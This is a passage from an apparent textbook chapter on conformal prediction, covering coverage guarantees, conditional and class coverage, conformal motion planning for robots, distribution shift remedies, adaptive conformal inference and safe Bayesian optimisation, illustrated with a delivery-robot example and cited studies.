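The guarantees so far hold only if the learner can represent the truth, whether as a function with a norm below B, a draw from the prior or one theory on a list. Conformal prediction doesn't need this condition, but its basic guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average and not necessarily for each input.

### From past errors to a margin

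Suppose the delivery robot has a neural network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers can draw a region around each prediction with split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, which Papadopoulos and colleagues described in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe. For the robot, it would go like this:

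1. The engineers train the network on one set of recordings and then freeze it.
2. They take n other recordings, the calibration set, and compute an error score s for each. Here the score is the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold q, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new situation x, the region contains every outcome y whose score would be at most q:

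$$\Gamma_\alpha(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le q\}.$$

With 99 calibration cases and an allowed error of α = 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 m, the region is a circle of radius 0.8 m around the predicted position, and the robot treats every point in it as possibly occupied.

The same method works for a network that chooses among labels. The score can be one minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, and the region becomes the list of labels with a high enough probability.

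### Why coverage survives a poor predictor

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases does not matter. Two common ways to get it are independent draws from one distribution and random sampling without replacement from a fixed collection (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

Put the new pedestrian's error together with the 99 calibration errors, and assume that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on. The pedestrian is inside the circle if the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This happens exactly when the new error is among the 90 smallest of all 100, so its probability is 90/100. For other values of n and α, the same argument gives

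$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\{Y \in \Gamma_\alpha(X)\} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This argument doesn't depend on how well the network predicts. Suppose the engineers replace it with a rule that predicts everybody will stand still. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s is then 2.8 m from the predicted position after two seconds, so the threshold might rise from 0.8 m to about 3 m. The circle still contains 90% of pedestrians, but a robot that keeps 3 m away from everyone will spend much of its time waiting.

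The freezing in step 1 matters because a network usually makes smaller errors on the recordings it was trained on than on new ones. If the engineers used those recordings for calibration, the new error would tend to rank near the top, and the circle would be too small.

### One calibration set

The 90% averages over calibration sets as well as pedestrians, but the maker has only one calibration set. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the coverage that a particular set delivers follows a known distribution, the beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 99 cases and α = 10%, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

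$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{101}} \approx 3.0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and about 6% give less than 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is just under one percentage point.

This variation is easy to miss in a test. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked a 95% guarantee for a simulated robot with noisy sensors in 500 trials, each with a new calibration set and one new case. Observed coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases. The small sets look as good as the large ones because the test averages over calibration sets, as the marginal guarantee does. Testing each calibration set on many new cases would reveal the variation.

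The size of the calibration set also limits how small α can be. With 99 scores and α = 0.1%, the threshold would be the 100th smallest score, which does not exist. The threshold is then infinite, and the robot has to treat the whole street as occupied. A finite threshold requires at least (1 − α)/α cases, which is 9 for α = 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

A maker who wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set it has can use the two-level version, in which coverage is at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ. With 99 calibration cases, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the threshold moves from the 90th to the 95th smallest error. An error counts as large if it is among the largest 10% of all errors the network would ever make. Coverage falls below 90% only if at most four of the 99 calibration errors are large, which has a probability of 2.5%. If the threshold were the 94th smallest error, coverage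 would also fall below 90% with five large errors, and the probability would be 6.1%, which exceeds δ.

The simpler bound that Colombo quotes and Lindemann and colleagues also give would raise the target coverage here by 12 percentage points, to above 100%, which would make the threshold infinite. The exact calculation is worth the extra effort when the calibration set is small.

The two-level version needs independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. If the robot will only ever meet 100 crossings and the engineers calibrate on 99 of them chosen at random, the marginal guarantee holds for the remaining one. But the calibration set determines which crossing remains, so coverage given that set is either 0% or 100%.

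Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for training. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, point out that users who ask for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% when the calibration set is small. They favour full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration but has to refit the classifier for each candidate label of each new image. Their method first discards unlikely labels with a conformal predictor that needs less compute, then refits only for the rest. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so if the total allowed is 10%, allowing 0.5% for the first stage leaves 9.5% for the second.

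Full conformal prediction reportedly gives more stable coverage than split methods, but this has been observed, not proved. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with continuous inputs, there is always some score for which its coverage is zero on nearly a fraction α of large training sets. The score in their proof is contrived, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better.

### What the average hides

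Suppose 95% of the robot's encounters are with people walking along the pavement, and 5% are with people who step out from behind parked vans. The network has learned little about the second kind, and its circles never contain them. For the first kind, the circle contains 18 of every 19. The overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times \tfrac{18}{19} + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.90.$$

The guarantee holds exactly, although the robot is wrong about everyone who steps out from behind a van. A two-level guarantee doesn't help, because it also averages over new cases. More calibration data of the same kind doesn't help either. With a million recordings, overall coverage would be almost exactly 90%, but coverage for people who step out from behind vans would still be zero.

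*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. A patient would want conditional coverage, meaning that the doctor's ranges are right at least 95% of the time for people with the same characteristics as that patient.

Earlier work by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, had shown that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a method that promises at least 1 − α coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. With inputs such as speed and distance, no calibration case matches the new one exactly. Unless we assume that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, people at that exact speed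 and distance might behave unlike people at similar ones, so only an unlimited interval is sure to cover the outcome.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share g of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall failure rate at or below αg, because then no group with a share of g or more can have a failure rate above α. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of encounters, the overall failure rate must be at most 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration cases.

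Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce meaningfully shorter intervals, on average, than this crude solution. How much wider the intervals become depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow the same normal distribution everywhere, an interval with 99.5% coverage is about 1.7 times as wide as one with 90%. Errors about pedestrians probably have longer tails, since a few people suddenly turn round or start running, and that would make the ratio larger.

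The theorem rules out only guarantees that make no assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores come from a mixture of distributions. But the user then has to defend that assumption, just as they would have to defend an assumption about a function's norm or a Bayesian prior.

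### Coverage by group and by class

If the engineers can name the groups in advance, they can calibrate each one separately. The robot would have one threshold for people in the open and another for people near parked vans, and each group would have its own marginal guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this needs only exchangeability.

Each group also needs enough calibration cases. Of 99 recordings, about five would involve a parked van. An allowed error of 10% requires at least nine, so the threshold for that group would be infinite. The engineers could make about 180 recordings, which should include about nine such cases, or they could park a van and record people walking round it, provided that those people behave like the ones the robot will meet. The robot must also be able to recognise the group before it knows the outcome, which is possible for parked vans but not for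 people who are about to answer a phone and stop.

Groups can overlap, as when a child steps out from behind a van at night. To handle this, Barber and colleagues calculate a slightly cautious threshold for every group that is large enough, then use the highest threshold among the groups the new case belongs to. They prove that the intervals stay close to the best possible of this form as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of calibration data.

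The engineers can also let the region vary in size by dividing each error by the spread the model predicts for it and calibrating the ratio. If the threshold for the ratio is 2, a predicted spread of 0.3 m gives a radius of 0.6 m, and a predicted spread of 1.5 m gives a radius of 3 m.

In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) build the spread from separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and use data to choose the balance between them. On 17 data sets, their intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those from two methods that each used one kind of uncertainty, and coverage stayed at the nominal level. Their main experiments used the same data to choose the balance and set the margin, so the guarantee does not strictly apply, but they also tested a version that used separate data for each. Varying the size of the intervals usually improves coverage in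 difficult cases, but only where the model's uncertainty estimate is higher for those cases. At the fork with the traffic island, the sampled networks all agreed on steering into the island, so the predicted epistemic uncertainty would have been tiny.

When the model predicts a label, the engineers can also set a separate threshold for each possible label. The list then includes every label whose score is within its own threshold. This gives class coverage, which means that among all images that really show a wheelchair, the list includes "wheelchair" at least 90% of the time. The robot does not need to know the class in advance, because it checks every label.

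### The worst class in three families of image models

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how far coverage for the worst class can fall below the average. They tested three families of vision-language models (VLMs), CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the candidate classes.

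One test used Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, with the same kind of photographs for calibration and testing. With CLIP, the lists included the correct car model 90% of the time overall, as the theorem guarantees, but only 18% of the time for the car model they missed most often. The lowest rate for any car model was 41% with OpenCLIP and 52% with SigLIP, which were both much more accurate than CLIP on these photographs.

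Some of this is chance, because with few test images per class, even a flawless method will appear to do badly on one class out of 196. Sharma and Dutta simulated a method with a true coverage of 90% in every class and found that its worst class would fall below 56% in only 2.5% of tests. CLIP's 18% is much too low for chance to explain, while SigLIP's 52% is close to that 56% threshold.

They also calibrated the models on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested them on sketches of the same classes. Exchangeability fails in this setting, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Average coverage fell only slightly, to about 86% for all three families, but coverage for the worst class was zero. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and almost no class would fall that low by chance. The table shows what happened when they tried to fix this for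 CLIP.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst class | Average number of labels listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 90% target | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold, 99.9% target | 99.8% | 31% | 453.4 |
| A threshold per class, set on photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| A threshold per class, set on sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Only labelled sketches of every class helped much without making the lists useless. Even with 15 sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class reached only about 53%. With five or fewer per class, every threshold was infinite and each list contained all 1,000 labels, as expected, because a finite threshold requires at least nine examples per class.

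CLIP's accuracy on photographs of a class was a poor predictor of that class's coverage on sketches. Across classes, the correlation between the two was only 0.14, while the correlation between coverage and accuracy on sketches was 0.70. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% stayed between 10% and 13%.

Sharma and Dutta measured coverage rather than harm, and failing to recognise a sketch of a toaster harms nobody. The result on cars is more worrying for the robot's maker because it required only a class that is hard for the model to classify, with no change in the data.

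### A tube around a predicted path

To use these regions for steering, the robot has to look several steps ahead. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, do this with complete recorded walks. They train a network on some of the walks and use the others for calibration:

1. For each moment t and each later moment τ, they compare the predicted and actual positions in every calibration walk. If a scene has several pedestrians, its score is the largest of their errors.
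2. The threshold for these scores, $C_{\tau|t}$, is the radius of a circle around each predicted position at time τ. Circles further ahead tend to be larger, and together they form a widening tube around the predicted path.
3. The planner chooses a path for the robot that keeps at least the safety distance ε plus $C_{\tau|t}$ away from each predicted position.
4. The robot takes one step along this path, observes where people are, and plans again.

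If the pedestrian is inside the circle and the robot is at least ε outside it, the distance between them is at least ε. There are T steps at which a pedestrian could leave the circle, so each step may have a failure probability of only α/T. By Boole's inequality,

$$P\left\{\|x_t - Y_{t,j}\| \ge \epsilon \text{ for every pedestrian } j \text{ and every } t = 1,\dots,T\right\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the robot and $Y_{t,j}$ that of pedestrian j. Only the circles one step ahead matter for the proof, because the robot plans again before it reaches the others.

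In their first experiment, a simulated robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps, with α = 5%. This allowed each step a 0.25% chance of failure, so with 2,000 calibration walks, the threshold was the fifth largest error. When they drew the whole tube at the start, it contained the pedestrians throughout in 498 of 500 test walks, or 99.6%. That is well above the promised 95%, probably because a pedestrian who leaves the tube at one step is often still outside it at the next, while Boole's inequality counts each such step separately. Replanning at each step gave more direct paths than following the first plan to the end.

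The theorem gives a marginal guarantee, which is narrower than "the robot is 95% safe". Over many pairs of a new calibration set and a new scene, the robot keeps its distance for the whole scene in at least 95% of the pairs. This requires that all the walks are independent draws from one distribution, that people walk the same way whatever the robot does, and that the planner finds a permissible path at every step.

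Each scene in this experiment lasted 2.5 seconds. In 100 such scenes, the robot could come too close in five on average, and all five could involve people stepping out from behind vans. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of planning "provably safe", which is accurate only if readers understand that the proof is about an average over scenes.

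The second experiment shows how practical needs can weaken the guarantee. A simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, planning twice a second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps. Because Lindemann and colleagues had few calibration walks, they divided the allowed 5% failure probability by 30 instead of 60, so Boole's inequality guarantees only that the failure probability over the whole drive is at most 10%. They also used the smallest threshold from any point in the drive for each number of steps ahead, and let the planner relax the distance requirement so that it would always find a path.

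The car came too close in one of 100 test drives, which the paper presents as confirmation of the theorem. The result is good evidence that the software works in this simulation, but because of those changes, the theorem no longer covers the software that was tested. The last change is also hard to avoid in practice, because when the tubes block every path, a strict planner gets stuck, just like a guardrail that can only refuse actions.

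## When the world differs from the calibration data

In the earlier example, the robot's circles contained 18 of every 19 people walking in the open and nobody who stepped out from behind a parked van, but coverage was still 90% because only 5% of encounters involved a van. Suppose the city moves the same robot to a street of workshops, where vans line the kerb and half of all encounters are with people stepping out from behind them. Coverage is now

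$$0.50 \times \tfrac{18}{19} + 0.50 \times 0 \approx 0.47.$$

The proportions of each kind of pedestrian have changed, but the network, the threshold and the way each kind behaves have not. The robot's software still reports 90% because it calculated that figure from the old recordings.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The pedestrian is inside the circle" is an event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the resulting bound on the loss of coverage:

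$$\left|P\{Y \in \Gamma_\alpha(X)\} - Q\{Y \in \Gamma_\alpha(X)\}\right| \le D_{TV}(P,Q),$$

where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. For the street of workshops, the distance is 45 percentage points, the increase in the share of van encounters. The actual loss is 42.6 points, so the bound is close to the truth in this case.

But the maker seldom knows the distance. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without the probability densities. Two finite samples of a continuous measurement almost never share a value, so the distance between the samples themselves is 1 even if both come from the same street. The distance also depends on outcomes, not just inputs, so the maker would need recordings of what people did on the new street. With enough of those, it could instead count how often the circles miss.

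A large distance may also be harmless. If everyone wears a winter coat in January and nobody does in July, the distance between the two sets of camera images is 1. The bound then allows coverage to fall to zero, although the network may predict people's movements just as well in July.

Correia and Louizos therefore bound a different quantity, the loss of coverage averaged over all nominal levels from 0% to 100%, which they can estimate from samples. But this average can be small even when the loss at the level of interest is large. Suppose coverage on the new street matches the nominal level up to 90% and stays at 90% for all higher levels. A nominal 99% region then loses nine points of coverage, while the average loss is only half a point. They also derive bounds for a single level, but found them less useful for correcting the regions.

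### A pandemic and a second hospital

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured how much coverage is lost under a real shift, using supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each of eight tasks, which involved predicting details of sales orders such as the payment terms, Lee trained 50 models with different random seeds on records from before February 2020. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 to calibrate prediction sets with 90% coverage and the other half to check them, then tested the same sets on records from after July.

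| Detail to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms of an order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms of an item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
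| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

The sales group was already below 90% in the first period. Lee attributes this to the large number of possible answers, but the conformal guarantee does not depend on that number, and there were more than 35,000 calibration records. A more likely reason is that the calibration records came from the first half of the period and the records used for the check came from the second half, so the shift had probably begun in between.

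Three standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but their scores were almost unrelated to how much coverage each task lost (the correlation was at most 0.19). One test trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time. With equal numbers of old and new records, that implies a total variation distance of at least 0.998. At that distance, the general bound could not rule out a total loss of coverage on any task, including the sales office, which lost about a tenth of a point. Another test flagged all eight tasks partly because Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, when the customary threshold is 0.1.

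The models for shipping conditions and sales group relied most on the sales document number, and hardly any document numbers appeared in both the training and the test records. When Lee repeated the procedure on records from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, the losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller, even though document numbers are new every year.

Lee suggests a warning sign that needs no new data: the share of a model's total reliance on its inputs that falls on the most important one. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. But two of the five tasks above the suggested limit of 40% kept most of their coverage, and the correlation was much weaker for neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main experiments. Chance also played a part. For the shipping point, the reported confidence interval implies a standard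 deviation of about 36 percentage points among the 50 models, so one copy could work well while another failed badly.

Coverage collapsed as severely in a medical example. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) used data on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, to train five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, then applied them to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The target coverage was again 90%. Actual coverage was between 80% and 98% on Indian patients held back for testing, and between 21% and 25% on the Boston patients.

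One of the models, a logistic regression, gave each Boston patient exactly one label, which was correct for 23.7% of them. The same share of Boston patients had the disease, so this is the result one would see if the model had labelled everyone ill. Eniolade names the lower share of ill patients, 23.7% compared with 62.5% in India, as the most direct cause of the models' poor calibration in Boston. But that difference cannot explain most of the lost coverage. Another model, a random forest, included the correct label for all but two of 61 Indian test patients. Even if both of those patients were healthy, a change in proportions alone would have left the model's coverage in Boston at about 93%, but it fell to 21%. The data the model received about healthy patients must therefore have been different in Boston. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing there, and Eniolade filled them in with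 typical values from the Indian patients.

Eniolade calls this a stress test, since the Boston records are a small demonstration set for trying out software, and the results do not estimate how the models would do in a clinic. A model based on boosted trees returned an empty set, meaning that neither "ill" nor "healthy" passed the threshold, for 53% of the Boston patients and 3% of the Indian ones. A hospital could notice that difference without knowing any diagnoses, so it could be a warning. But the logistic regression was wrong about three in four Boston patients and returned no empty sets for them, so the hospital would have had no such warning.

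### Remedies and what they must know

If the maker knows how the mix of inputs has changed, it can reweight the calibration cases. Each case with input x gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were. On the street of workshops, a recording with a van gets the weight 0.50/0.05 = 10, and a recording in the open 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The threshold then rises until the circles contain 90% of the total weight, which requires them to include four in five of the people who step out from behind vans. The cost is a less precise threshold, because a few heavy recordings now determine it. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 recordings are worth about 190 equally weighted ones.

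Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that reweighting assumes the maker knows the ratio or can estimate it very accurately, and that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way as before. If the people behind the vans used to be drivers and are now children playing, the coverage is wrong even though the weights are right. Reweighting also cannot help with inputs that never occurred in calibration, such as ice, because there are no recordings of them to weight.

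A maker that doesn't know how the world will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much it will change. Robust methods choose a region that works for every distribution within a certain distance of the old one, a set called a ball. If the shift is at most 5 percentage points in total variation distance, regions with a nominal coverage of 95% still cover at least 90%. But to guarantee 90% under a shift of 10 points, the nominal level would have to be 100%, and the robot would have to treat the whole street as occupied. Other distances give less drastic results, but Gibbs and Candès note that one such method has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift, so the user has to supply it.

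Many users simply pick the size of the ball. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier robot planners of the kind it studies treat the size as a tuning parameter. These planners use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Gracia and colleagues instead calculate from recorded runs how large the ball must be to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence. This is an improvement, but the calculation only accounts for having seen a limited number of runs from a fixed distribution. If the floor becomes slippery after the recordings, the new distribution may lie outside the ball.

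Unlabelled data from the new setting are often plentiful, and pseudo-labels are a way to use them. The classifier labels the new cases itself, and the maker calibrates as if those labels were correct. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove that coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - L - \kappa\rho.$$

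L is the classifier's loss on the old data, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a narrowly correct one as something between 0 and 1. κ limits how quickly the classifier's scores change with the input, and ρ measures how far the inputs have moved within each class. With α = 10% and a loss of 10%, the guarantee is down to 80% even without any shift. The proof also assumes that each class is as common as before, which was far from true of the two hospitals. If a model had classified everyone in Boston as ill, its pseudo-labels would have matched those predictions, and calibration would not have revealed the error.

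Pseudo-labels make the classifier's errors look too small because they are always the labels it ranks highest. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set using old labelled data. They tested this on distorted images of digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with ten classes each and a target of 80%. The numbers in brackets are the average number of labels per set.

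| Images | Calibrated on old data | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels, random if unsure | True labels of new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild distortion | 72% | 78% | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| Digits, strong distortion | 24% | 33% | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| Photographs, mild distortion | 76% | 70% | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| Photographs, strong distortion | 30% | 29% | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |

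Plain pseudo-labels did worse than no correction on the photographs. The version with random labels came close to the target or exceeded it in three of the four rows, but its sets were larger than necessary under mild distortion. It fell 27 points short on strongly distorted digits, and a user without true labels could not have told that row from the others.

A few true labels from the new setting remove most of this guesswork. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits a small set of newly labelled cases in two. The method uses one part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model's answer will be correct. It then uses the audit model's output to adjust the old model's probabilities, and calibrates on the other part. Because the calibration cases come from the new population, marginal coverage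 holds there regardless of the shift or how poor the two models are.

Another version of the method calibrates separately for cases where the audit model trusts the old model and cases where it doesn't. Coverage within the truly unreliable group can then fall short by up to

$$(1+\alpha)\,\frac{\text{share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group}}{\text{share of cases in the unreliable group}}.$$

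If 10% of cases are unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, coverage at α = 10% could fall 22 points short of the 90% target, so the method guarantees only 68% coverage where the old model is weakest. The guarantee also holds only while the new population stays the same. A hospital that has just collected 100 diagnoses can use the method, but would need new diagnoses if the population changes again.

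### Adjusting the margin after every miss

For a world that keeps changing, Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference. It treats the nominal error rate as a dial and turns it after each observation. If $\alpha_t$ is the setting at step t, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 when the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, the next setting is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

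With a target miss rate of α = 10% and the step size γ = 0.005 from the paper's experiments, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. A lower setting makes the next region larger. A larger γ makes the method react faster but also makes the size of the regions vary more.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. Once $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the region includes every possible outcome, so the next step cannot be a miss and the setting rises again. Above 1 the region is empty, and the opposite happens. The setting therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

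$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

For a starting level of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.905/5 = 0.181, which allows an average error rate of 28% instead of 10%, an excess of 18 percentage points. The equation on the left shows that the excess after a fresh start is at most 0.105/5, or 2.1 points, which occurs when the setting ends at its minimum of −0.005.

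Suppose the robot spends an hour on a square where nobody moves, and its predictions are almost perfect. The setting rises by 0.0005 at each step and reaches 0.9 after 1,600 steps, when the circles are tiny. If the robot then turns into a busy street, its error rate over the next 1,000 steps can exceed the target by the full 18 points. It could miss about 200 times in a row before the regions become unlimited.

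### A long-run average and a single moment

Adaptive conformal inference can achieve good average coverage while failing in the dangerous cases. If every tenth person the robot meets steps out from behind a van, and its circle misses each of these people, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045. The nine successes in between raise it by the same total, so the method makes no lasting correction. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* that methods of this kind give up the guarantee at each time step in exchange for coverage in the long run.

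Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, its coverage varied no more than it would if each day's interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. A version with a fixed setting strayed far from the target for several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. This is good evidence that the method adapts. But a 90% target allows 50 misses in 500 days, and they could all fall in the worst ten weeks of a crisis, when an investor most needs the intervals.

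They also proved a result about shorter periods, but it assumes that the user knows the size of the shift, that the data follow a hidden Markov model (a process driven by an unseen state that changes at random), and that nobody refits the prediction model along the way. In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they write that none of these can reasonably be expected in practice, and they replace the result with one that adapts to shifts of unknown and changing size.

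Adapting can also make the regions too large to be useful. When Lee applied adaptive conformal inference to the three supply-chain tasks that had collapsed, coverage rose by between 47 and 72 points. But for the sales group, the regions grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, so a clerk would learn very little from a list of more than 300 sales groups.

A robot can at least respond to a growing prediction region by becoming more careful. Huang and colleagues had a simulated car switch from a fast driving policy to a cautious one whenever the predicted distance to the nearest car, minus an adaptive margin, became too small. They trained everything at 20 to 30 metres per second and then raised the top speed to 50. Each drive ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The fast policy alone lasted 13.3 seconds on average, and the switching policy lasted 34.9. That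 is a large gain, but the average still implies that at least one drive in eight ended in a crash. The 90% coverage in this experiment applied to the predicted distance, and the theorem does not convert it into a collision rate.

The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. A robot can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path after two seconds, but a clinic may wait months for a diagnosis and would keep using the old setting until then.

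Observed errors can reveal shifts that a model's own uncertainty does not. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car's world model, a network that predicts what the car will observe next, and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble's disagreement stayed low there, so a safety filter that relied on it did not detect the change, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the car then observes, and uses adaptive conformal inference on these errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It judges safety by the worst state within that radius. When the car entered the zone, the prediction error jumped and the filter steered the car away in time.

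Their theorem limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. But they cap the radius at a value from earlier calibration drives to keep the car from driving too cautiously, and the theorem assumes that the new drive is exchangeable with those drives. If the calibration drives had no slippery zone either, the assumption fails in the situation they designed the filter for. The simulation result is encouraging, but it comes from the filter's behaviour rather than the guarantee.

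### Safe optimisation with a budget for violations

The same updating rule offers a way around the main weakness of SafeOpt, whose guarantee depends on an upper limit B on the norm of an unknown function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, keep SafeOpt's search but let the factor β, which sets the width of the error bars, depend on how many unsafe trials have occurred. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, tracks a caution level u:

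$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha').$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if trial t was unsafe, η is the step size, and α′ is an internal target, set a little below the permitted share α of unsafe trials to allow for the finite length of the run. The algorithm chooses β so that a normal distribution has probability u within β standard deviations of its mean. A caution level of u = 0.95 gives β ≈ 2. At a level of 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm may try only settings the engineers already know are safe. With η = 2, as in most of the experiments, a single unsafe trial at a caution level of 0 is normally enough to return the algorithm to those settings.

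At most a fraction α of the trials in a run are unsafe, no matter what the function looks like or how wrong the kernel is. The proof uses only the count of unsafe trials and the safety of the starting settings, so it should still hold if the machine changes during the run, as long as those settings stay safe.

The algorithm needs a correct safe-or-unsafe label for each trial. If measurements are noisy, the engineers need a bound on how often large errors occur, and the guarantee becomes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of unsafe trials is at most α. For 25 trials, δ = 10% and normally distributed noise, a trial counts as safe only if its reading is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the safety limit. If the robot must keep 0.5 m from the test dummy and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm, any reading below 0.63 m counts as a violation.

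Zhang and colleagues compared SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP on a simulated problem in which the kernel's length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, had a violation rate above 30% for much of a run of 50 trials, even though Zhang and colleagues gave it the norm calculated with the correct kernel. SAFE-BOCP, with a permitted rate of 30%, stayed below that limit throughout and found a slightly better solution. When the kernel and norm were correct, SafeOpt had no violations, and the two algorithms found solutions of similar quality.

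The choice between them depends on how much harm a violation does. In another experiment, an unsafe trial is a film that the viewer rates below 4 out of 5, and a limit on the share of bad recommendations is enough. For the patient whose brain stimulator needs tuning, a 10% limit over 20 trials permits two unsafe settings, and the guarantee does not distinguish between a setting that causes brief discomfort and one that causes a seizure. A 1% limit would permit no unsafe settings in 20 trials, but the algorithm could be certain to meet that limit only by staying with settings that her doctors already knew to be safe.

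## When acting on the model changes what it must predict

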